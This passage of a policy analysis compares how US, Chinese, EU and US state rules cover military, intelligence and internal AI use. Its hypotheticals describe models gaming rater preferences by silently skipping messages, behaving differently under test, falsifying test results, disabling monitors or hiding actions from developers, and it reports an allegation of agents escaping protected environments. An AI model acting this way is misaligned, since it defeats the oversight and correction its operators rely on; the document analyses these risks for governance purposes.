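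| Document | Deadline in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09, section 3(a) | 3 September | No revised text appears to be public |
| Policy for AI in national security systems, section 3(c) | 3 September | No policy appears to be public |
| Classified annex, section 3(d) | 3 September | Secret; unclear whether officials have issued it |
| Strategy and guidance on AI risk, section 5(e) | 3 October, for submission | Unclear |
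| Testing methods, section 5(f) | 3 October, for submission | Unclear; publication only "where appropriate" |

Officials may have completed all five without publishing them, because the White House did not require publication by the deadline. If they missed a deadline, nobody outside the executive branch could sue them under the memorandum, because it creates no enforceable rights. In the example, the intelligence agency may be following a strict internal policy or none at all, and the people its tool ranks cannot find out which.

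### Controllability, steerability and misalignment

NSPM-11 requires national-security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". Steerability means "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".

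Of the two, steerability is closer to alignment because it concerns a system's internal behaviour as well as its results. An agency could read it as a reason to study what a model has learned to pursue. But being able to shape a model's behaviour does not prove that the shaping worked.

Suppose the intelligence agency uses a model to summarise intercepted messages. During training, analysts gave higher ratings to short reports, and the model learned to skip long messages that were hard to summarise. Engineers can retrain the model, so it is steerable. Analysts read every report and can switch the model off, so it also seems controllable. But nobody notices that the model skips messages, because those messages never appear in a report.

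To find it, someone would have to check a sample of the discarded messages by hand. A model that behaved differently when it detected a test would be even harder to catch, because ordinary testing would produce reassuring results. The definitions allow agencies to look for such faults but do not require them to. The testing methods due in October could add that requirement if agencies had to use them.

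The term "steerability" also does not specify whose objectives the system should pursue. Nguyen interprets it as following the commander's intent. A system that followed an unlawful order perfectly would meet that standard, so the memorandum needs other provisions for unlawful orders. It forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

The strategy under section 5(e) aims more narrowly to ensure the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems. These are the traditional goals of computer security, and they suit the threat of a foreign intelligence service stealing or altering a model. The model that skips long messages could meet all three, since no one has stolen it, tampered with it or interrupted it.

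Incident reporting is weaker still. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as covering malfunctions, attacks, data loss and intentional or unintentional declines in performance, but no operative provision in the public text uses the term. The related duties may be in the classified annex, or the drafters may have dropped them and kept the definition. The memorandum's contract terms could also delay repairs, because a supplier that discovered a fault would need the government's approval before making a material change.

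### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed public rules on US military AI. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest available version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, which is why NSPM-11 addresses its orders to a "Secretary of War".

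Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Most new weapons of this type need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put them into use. At the second stage, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
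- operators can understand its controls and deactivate its functions;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The Department of Defense's directive requires rigorous testing of AI in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and further testing after changes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* understates this when it reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The requirement is the closest of the public rules described here to a test for misalignment, but the directive does not set a pass mark, and the department judges the results itself.

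Some weapons do not need review and approval by senior officials. One exception covers operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon used against a particular formation of tanks selected by the operator is semi-autonomous, but one authorised to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous and needs the review. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

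The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Four officials may request a waiver. This exemption is granted case by case, but the directive sets no expiry date and requires no report or public summary. It involves less paperwork than the veterans' hospital would need to skip one step of its impact assessment.

The public cannot easily check how the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes repeated requests for the Pentagon to say whether it had assessed any autonomous weapons.

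### What it leaves out

The directive applies only to weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities, even autonomous ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the official in charge, Michael Horowitz, as saying that other policies already governed cyber systems. That was a reasonable answer for the software of 2023, but the exclusion leaves a larger gap once AI agents can break into networks by themselves, because the directive's review and emergent-behaviour tests do not apply to them.

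The senior review also doesn't cover training a model or analysing intelligence, because neither is a weapon system. The Pentagon could train a frontier model on classified data without that review. If it later put the model into an autonomous missile, the officials would examine the missile, but only after training had determined what the model could do.

Software that recommends targets to a human is harder to classify. If it is part of a weapon, it comes under the directive's rules for semi-autonomous weapons. If it is a separate program that gives analysts a list of possible targets, the directive probably does not cover it. Such programs already play a large part in war. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026. The military's use of AI came under scrutiny after a US strike mistakenly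 hit an Iranian girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Those reports do not establish that an AI system chose the school, but they show why errors in software that only recommends targets can matter as much as errors in a weapon.

The rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered could close some of these gaps or weaken the existing review. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a ninety-day rewrite risked friendly fire and civilian deaths if it reduced safeguards. He also asked how the new version would handle targeting recommendations from decision-support software. He had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter later that month.

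The Pentagon's public statements do not make the existing rules clearer. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it leaves undefined. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and the 2023 text does not add that requirement. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

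In mid-2026, a Senate committee approved a bill that would define the phrase. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. NOTUS adds that the Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Both M-25-21 and the public text of NSPM-11 lack an incident-reporting requirement, and the bill would add one only for weapons.

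### Guardrails removed, or continuity

EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argues that NSPM-11 removed guardrails. The memorandum says agencies must respect constitutional rights, but in EPIC's view it gives them little information on how to do so, whereas the Biden framework listed concrete steps. EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", since US law also protects many non-citizens. This second objection is weaker because the same passage requires agencies to comply with the Constitution and, as EPIC points out, the executive branch has no power to ignore the rights of non-citizens.

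Horowitz, who left the Pentagon after working on the 2023 directive, sees "more continuity than change". The Biden and Trump memoranda both make humans responsible for the use of AI. Horowitz also thinks it is sensible to update Directive 3000.09, given how fast the technology has changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the memorandum on the group's behalf as modernising defence and intelligence institutions.

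Horowitz mainly compares the old and new principles, which are similar, while EPIC mainly compares the detailed rules. Judging from the public record, EPIC is right about those rules. The list of banned uses, the minimum practices and the limits on waivers are gone, and nothing public has replaced them. The old framework required a test before the intelligence agency turned on its surveillance tool, and a statement that commanders are accountable does not require one.

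Both sides wrote in June, before the new documents were due. Horowitz's view would look much stronger if the policy under section 3(c) restored most of the old practices. Horowitz also doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, and wanted Congress to keep watching. Nguyen, who defended the memorandum's approach more strongly, wanted Congress to write its main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules. A statute would last longer than a memorandum, which any president can rescind in a single sentence, as NSPM-11 did with NSM-25.

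## How China's generative AI rules leave out non-public and state use

China's main rules on generative AI contain no national-security exemption, but they leave out nearly all intelligence and military systems because they apply only to services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central bodies issued these rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July 2023. The Measures do not cover a surveillance tool that an intelligence agency uses itself, or a model that a company uses to draft its own invoices.

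### Article 2

Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide content "to the public" in mainland China. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the article's last paragraph excludes enterprises, research institutions, public cultural bodies and others that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without having offered the public a service. The exclusion does not expire, but an organisation loses it for any service it opens to the public.

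The paragraph does not mention government departments or the armed forces, but its list is open-ended. The official Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), ends the list with 等, "and so on". State bodies hardly need to be listed, because the opening sentence already limits the Measures to public services. Under this wording, a ministry that opened a chatbot to citizens would be a provider with the same duties as a company.

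The Chinese Measures cite national security as a reason to regulate, whereas the EU and the United States treat it as a ground for exempting systems. Article 4 of the Measures bans content that endangers national security. Sun and Zeng wrote in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the CAC's main concern in the draft version was the use of the technology to manipulate public opinion and mobilise people with sensitive or false information. A model that only its developer's staff can use poses little risk of that kind, but it could still deceive its testers or copy files it has no permission to open.

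### The April 2023 draft

The CAC published a draft for comment in April 2023, and many English-language readers took it to reach much further than the final rules. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated its second article as covering services to the public and also "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products. On that reading, a laboratory would have come under the rules before anyone outside it had used its model.

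Sun and Zeng call this translation misleading. They read the draft as applying to developers only if they also served the public. The Chinese sentence supports them, because it joins developing or using a product and serving the public in a single condition. But *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, treated the exclusion of research and internal use as a change from the draft. The draft probably never covered a purely internal model, but companies had to rely on a disputed reading of one sentence until the final text removed the doubt.

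The draft rules required a security assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public. Article 17 of the final rules requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which is close to what a group of seven Chinese scholars had proposed. The draft also required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, while the final rules require "effective measures" to improve the data.

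The published explanations for the narrower scope are commercial. Duan and colleagues write that it spared developers much of the compliance work while they were building models, and reassured companies that wanted AI for internal work. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* adds that organisations were expected to adopt the technology widely, and that regulating in-house tools like public ones would have slowed them. An official question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, personal data, data security and discrimination as the problems that prompted the Measures. None of these sources mentions military or intelligence needs, so the freedom state systems gained looks like a by-product of industrial policy.

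### Duties that a non-public system avoids

An internal or state system that does not serve the public avoids all of the following:

- **Assessment and filing.** Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.
- **Training-data rules.** Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for personal data, and check the work of the people who label data.
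- **Content duties.** Providers must label generated images and video. When they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
- **Inspection.** Regulators can require a provider to explain its training data, models and algorithms.
- **Disclosure and complaints.** Providers must state whom the service is for and what it does, and must handle complaints. Users can also complain to the authorities.

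The Measures offer something on each of the five functions of civilian oversight, but their incident reporting concerns illegal content and unlawful users. A provider that found its model disabling a monitoring tool would have no clear duty to report it under Article 14. An exempt system therefore loses less protection against misalignment than the Measures' coverage of all five functions suggests.

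Public services are also easier to police. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked licences required under earlier rules. App stores cannot screen a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because it is never submitted to them.

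Sun and Zeng point out that China's earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, apply to services whether the customer is a person, a business or the general public. A company that supplied an image generator to other firms over the internet might therefore be outside the Interim Measures but still have duties under the deep-synthesis rules.

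Some research also needs an ethics review. Under trial measures that took effect in December 2023, outside experts must re-examine certain projects after the institution's own committee has reviewed them. These projects include developing models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. The review applies even without a public launch, but the developer's own committee makes many of the decisions.

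### Military and secret status

The Interim Measures exclude a system based on whom it serves. Separate provisions limit how other laws apply to systems that are military or hold state secrets. Those laws otherwise cover internal systems too.

The Cybersecurity Law covers anyone who builds, operates or uses a network in mainland China, including a ministry or a laboratory with no public customers. Operators must protect their networks and report security incidents. Amendments in force since January 2026 added a provision on AI. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed in 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), calls the new text a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. That description is generous, because the provision mostly commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, and it sets no specific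 test for developers to pass.

The Data Security Law requires organisations to manage the security of their data and report data incidents. It also requires government departments to follow a strict approval procedure before they hire a company to process official data, and then to supervise that company. If the data include state secrets, the state-secrets law applies. A classified information system must pass an inspection before it goes into use. This is a form of prior approval, but its purpose is to prevent leaks, so a model that ranked the wrong people for surveillance could still pass.

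The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The Commission does not answer to the government ministries that wrote the Interim Measures. Even if the CAC deleted "to the public" from Article 2, its rules would not bind the military.

China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, is part of the government, not the armed forces, so the military provisions do not cover it. Secrecy law governs its classified data.

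A few published rules do cover military software and data. A 2010 regulation on the quality of weapons and equipment requires independent testing of software that affects a weapon's performance or safety. In August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the legislature reviewed a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law with provisions on how the state collects, uses and secures data for mobilisation. Neither shows how the armed forces test a general-purpose model, whether they record its failures or who can order them to stop using it. There is little public evidence on these practices, and the Commission may have secret rules.

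### From a training run to a chatbot

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a frontier model and uses it internally for six months to write code. It then supplies the model to a ministry and finally launches a chatbot.

| Step | Duties that begin under the Interim Measures | Main duties under other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Network security, data security and personal-data protection; ethics review for some projects |
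| Six months of internal use | None | The same, including reports of security incidents |
| Supply to a ministry | Probably none if only officials use the model | The ministry approves and supervises the laboratory's work on official data; a classified system needs an inspection |
| Public chatbot | Assessment and filing, if the chatbot can influence public opinion; all the duties on training data, content, inspection and complaints | The earlier duties continue |

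During the six months, the laboratory could let hundreds of AI agents work on its own servers without telling the CAC. If an agent broke into another company's network, the Cybersecurity Law would probably require the laboratory to report it. If an agent falsified its test results without causing a security incident, the laboratory would not have to report it.

The ministry's position is the least certain. The Measures do not define "the public", and according to Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, the authorities will probably decide case by case. Sun and Zeng had already asked whether the draft covered a service open only to certain public institutions. The Measures probably do not apply if officials use the model for their own work, but probably do if the ministry connects it to a telephone line for citizens. The laboratory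 might then be a provider too, because Article 22 covers services provided through a programming interface.

Launching the chatbot also affects work the laboratory has already finished, because Article 7 governs how providers handle data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A laboratory that had not tracked where its data came from might be unable to explain its sources to an inspector once the chatbot launched. Developers that plan to sell to the public therefore have a reason to keep records from the start, which a laboratory working only for the army does not have. The ministry's private copy remains outside the Measures after the launch, although a CAC inspector who examined the chatbot would learn something about the model that both use.

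### Loss of control in frameworks, standards and drafts

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, addresses loss of control more directly than the Interim Measures do. It lists AI escaping human control as a risk, and the revised version makes preventing this one of its principles. Because it also advises developers, it covers unreleased models. But it is guidance and does not legally bind laboratories, ministries or the military.

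The most detailed standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), is narrower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates its title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures. Its annex of risks covers training data and generated content, which suits a chatbot better than an agent acting on its own. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, but regulators can still use it to judge a public service. CSET's translator doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models.

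China still had no dedicated national AI law in early November 2026, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which, taken literally, would include training and internal use. But the legislature's plan for 2026 lists AI only among projects that it may consider once drafting has advanced.

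Academics have moved faster, though none of their drafts has legal force. An earlier scholars' draft, which CSET also translated, would require developers, providers and users to take measures to keep AI safe and reliable, whether or not they serve the public. 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026) reported that Zhejiang University released a draft of 99 articles in September 2026. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, describes a second version from November with rules for AI agents. Its examples are an agent that orders the wrong meal and one that pays a bill on a user's behalf. These concern the limits of an agent's authority, which is related to loss of control, but on the scale of a consumer dispute.

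Zhi also wants the rules on filing, transparency and assessment moved from ministerial regulations into higher-ranking law. This would matter more for state systems than for companies because the national legislature, unlike the CAC, can bind both ministries and the armed forces. So far, the legislature has left military networks and military data to the Commission. If it did the same in an AI law, the Hangzhou laboratory could face duties from its first day of training, while a military laboratory building the same model would follow whatever rules the Commission set.

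## Rules triggered by purpose and rules triggered by capability

China's Interim Measures and the EU AI Act's rules for systems are purpose-based, so whether they apply depends on what people use or sell an AI system for. Capability-based rules apply according to what a model can do, or a stand-in such as the computing power used to train it. If misalignment comes from the model and not from its use, capability-based rules should catch it more reliably. The EU, California and New York have adopted some capability-based rules, but it is often unclear how far these rules apply to exempt work.

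### The argument against purpose as a test

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model acquires dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving its overseers, during training.
2. These tendencies can appear while the developer's own staff use the model, before it has a customer.
3. They do not depend on who the customer is.
4. So a rule that stops applying because the purpose is military or intelligence work will miss them.

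Training can give a model a hidden aim. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and then audited it. Because they put the objective there deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. A model that is honest in a chat window might also behave differently when it has a deadline, passwords and permission to edit its own logs, and a tester who saw it only in chat would not find out.

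There is better evidence that problems can start before a model has a customer. Developers commonly deploy a model internally first, when only their own organisation can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers also use internal models to help build the next generation, and this work can require giving the models access to the company's code and safety controls. Four advocacy groups allege in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked an outside platform.

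The claim that tendencies do not depend on the customer is the weakest of the three. It holds for the original model, but customers often want their own version. In the earlier example, the model learned to skip long messages because of how an intelligence agency's analysts had rated its reports. An armed force might also want a model trained on material that a developer would normally leave out, such as working cyberattacks. Researchers have trained models on narrowly harmful data to study the effect on misalignment. If such training makes a model behave worse in general, military versions could be more misaligned than civilian ones. The claim would then be false, but the exemption would be even harder to defend.

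However, if a company tests its model before public release and fixes a fault, an intelligence agency that buys the same version benefits from the fix even though no rule protects the agency. The exemption does the most damage when a model has no civilian version or when a fault first arises after civilian testing.

### What purpose does change

Defenders of purpose-based rules can reply that the danger from a misaligned model depends on what it can reach, how much harm a failure would do and who monitors it, as well as on its tendencies. An intelligence agency may run a model on a network with no internet connection, where it could not copy itself to an outside server, and may limit its use to vetted staff, while a public chatbot has millions of anonymous users.

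This is true, but not all the differences favour exempt programmes. An isolated network may hold the names of informants or connect to weapons. Isolation doesn't stop a model from leaving messages out of its summaries, and vetting is meant to catch disloyal people, not faulty software. A doctor can re-examine a patient whom the hospital's tool has ranked too low, whereas an error in a list of targets may kill people before anyone checks it. The reply is a good reason to adapt safeguards to each use rather than remove them.

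Purpose-based rules also cover risky uses of less capable models, which capability-based rules miss. The hospital's tool could harm patients even if it ran on a small, old model far below any computing-power threshold, and a regulator who looked only at frontier models would never examine it.

### EU duties on the most capable models

The AI Act has purpose-based rules for AI systems and capability-based duties for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission can add models below the usual threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to this category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

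A code of practice that developers can sign applies these duties to a model's whole life, including development before release. Signatories must assess whether a model can automate AI research, and may continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They must also describe how they have used the model, including any use in building other models.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. But ESM3 falls below the 10²⁵ threshold, and it probably doesn't count as general-purpose, because the Commission, in its guidelines, looks for models that can generate language. A defence laboratory's specialised model could fall outside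 the duties for the same reason, before anyone considered the national-security exclusion.

The national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only AI "systems", whereas the same article's exclusions for scientific research and pre-release testing cover "AI systems or AI models". Legislators therefore presumably did not mean the national-security exclusion to cover general-purpose models. On this reading, a company that sells a frontier model to an EU country's defence ministry must still meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, although the ministry's own system is exempt.

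A government could answer that the opening sentence of Article 2(3) protects national powers over security regardless of which entity does the work. It could also cite Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article 346 is a strong argument against a duty to send the Commission a report on a secret model, but a weak one against a duty to test the model, because the company can run the tests without disclosing anything to the EU.

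### Models that never reach the market

The EU's model duties apply to developers that place a model on the market, so a model that stays inside its developer's organisation may not be covered. Pistillo calls the question open. The best argument for coverage is based on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Since a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much work, most internal deployment would meet this description.

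But the same recital exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's next product would probably not qualify, but one that sorts staff expenses might. If only employees in California use the model, the Act may also not apply until someone in the EU uses its output.

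A separate exclusion covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research that develops a product. On this reading, a model that researchers build to study deception in a laboratory would be exempt, but one that speeds up the development of commercial models would not. A military research institute could rely on this exclusion only until it gave the model an operational task.

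A ministry that trains a frontier model for its own intelligence work would almost certainly not be subject to the model duties. It does not sell the model, Article 2(3) exempts the system that contains it, and the ministry can rely on the state's powers over national security. The EU's capability-based duties are therefore most likely to apply to exempt work when a company supplies the model.

### California and New York

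The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, explicitly covers internal use of AI models. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use evades its controls. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

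Developers must report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and also requires summaries on internal use. Developers must report incidents within seventy-two hours, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

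These laws apply before a model has a customer, but they provide little independent scrutiny. The developer assesses its own model, and the state receives a confidential summary. A risk also counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that quietly omitted messages from intelligence reports would rarely pose such a risk.

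Both laws cover federal work only in part, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion to SB 53 by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Only two of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident depend on catastrophic risk, so the exclusion is narrower than it looks. It could affect reports of harm from a catastrophic risk and reports of a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases such a risk. A developer must still report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It must also report the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) if death or injury results.

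Suppose a model that plans supply routes for the Pentagon hides its actions from its developer's monitoring software. The developer could argue that it need not file a report because any danger comes from a lawful federal activity. A better reading is that the exclusion for such activities covers harm the government lawfully causes, such as deaths in an attack. A model that deceives its developer is not carrying out a federal activity. No court appears to have decided the point.

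SB 53 has a second exception that may matter more. The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract forbade the developer to disclose anything about a classified model, the developer would not have to file an incident report that revealed such information. It would still have to assess the model, because it could do so without disclosing anything. But the developer and the federal body can create the conflict in a contract that the public never sees, and the exception lasts as long as the contract does. New York's law has no such clause.

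Neither exception helps a foreign government. If the company sold the same model to the French defence ministry, the California law would apply to the company in full.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

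### Federal limits on state rules

Even without these exceptions, a state could not regulate the Pentagon's own AI, because the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly unless Congress consents. The Supreme Court derives this doctrine from the supremacy of federal law in the US Constitution. States also may not single out the government or its contractors for worse treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to people doing federal work at a former nuclear-weapons site.

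Contractors have less protection against state laws that treat everybody alike. In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), the Court let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to a dairy that supplied an army camp. But in *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), it barred Arkansas from requiring a state licence for a company building on an air force base, because the requirement would have let the state second-guess the federal government's choice of contractor.

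SB 53 and the RAISE Act look more like the milk prices, because they apply to every large developer and mostly require plans and reports. New York has one rule closer to the licence, which bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. If the company built a model for the Pentagon in New York, federal lawyers could cite the Arkansas case. The comparison is imperfect, since the statement covers the company's ownership and contact details, not its fitness for the work. The federal government would have a much stronger case if a state tried to penalise a company for a feature that the Pentagon had ordered.

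Congress could also override the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but would also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain. SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

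Federal pre-emption of state laws could widen the national-security exemption. A company that builds a model for the Pentagon still has some duties under California law. If Congress replaced state laws with a statute that excluded national security systems, as the White House's civilian AI directives do, the company would lose those duties and might have no federal ones in their place.

### Executive Order 14409

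The federal government has its own capability-based scheme, but it is voluntary and concerns hacking. President Trump set it up in an order signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials sixty days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

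Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to protecting systems against attack. The order would not stop the NSA from looking for misalignment during the thirty days, but the test that selects the models does not measure it, so a deceptive model with modest hacking skills might never qualify for review.

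The rest of the scheme is hard to judge because the government has not published the framework. Hess (2026) reported in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that it left out open-weight models made by US companies. Review before release would be especially useful for these models because anyone can download and run them, so developers cannot recall them afterward. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. The article's full title calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. That description has some basis, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

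The order does not exempt national-security work, but it ties its review period to a planned release. A developer that builds a model for one agency and does not plan to release it further has no release date to which the review period could be tied. The order therefore gives a national-security agency early access to civilian models but gives no civilian agency access to national-security ones.

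### One model in three settings

Suppose a company with offices in California and New York trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. It releases a chatbot to the public in the United States and the EU. It then signs a contract with a defence ministry that covers intelligence analysis and the dispatch of rescue teams in civilian emergencies, and later builds a separate version that only the ministry's intelligence staff will use. In the table, "the ministry" means an EU country's defence ministry under the AI Act and the Pentagon under the American rules.

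| Rule | Public chatbot | Mixed-use contract | Version only for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systems | Duties depend on the chatbot's use | The company must comply for emergency dispatch; the intelligence use is exempt | Exempt |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies | Applies | Probably applies to the company, but a government could contest it |
| SB 53 | Applies | Applies unless it strictly conflicts with the contract | Same, with doubt about risks from lawful federal activity |
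| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Applies | Applies, within the limits of federal immunity | Same, with the same doubt about federal activity |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review, if the NSA designates the model | Voluntary review, if the company also plans a wider release | No release to trigger the review period |

The state laws may have less effect on the ministry's version than the table suggests. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it supplies a new or substantially modified model to an outside customer, including the Pentagon. But the company may redact whatever it must for national security, as long as it keeps the full text for five years and explains the redactions where possible. The duty to report incidents also depends on what the company knows, and its engineers may never learn of an incident on a classified network they cannot enter.

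Even these duties would not apply if the Pentagon trained the model itself. The RAISE Act covers only non-governmental developers, SB 53's main duties depend on annual revenue, and intergovernmental immunity would block either state from extending its law to the Pentagon.

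## How civilian frontier AI work can acquire national-security status

Most frontier models start as civilian products, and a national-security exemption applies to them only when part of the work becomes military, intelligence or classified. That part may be a single deployment (a copy of the finished model run for a particular customer) or the training that produced the model.

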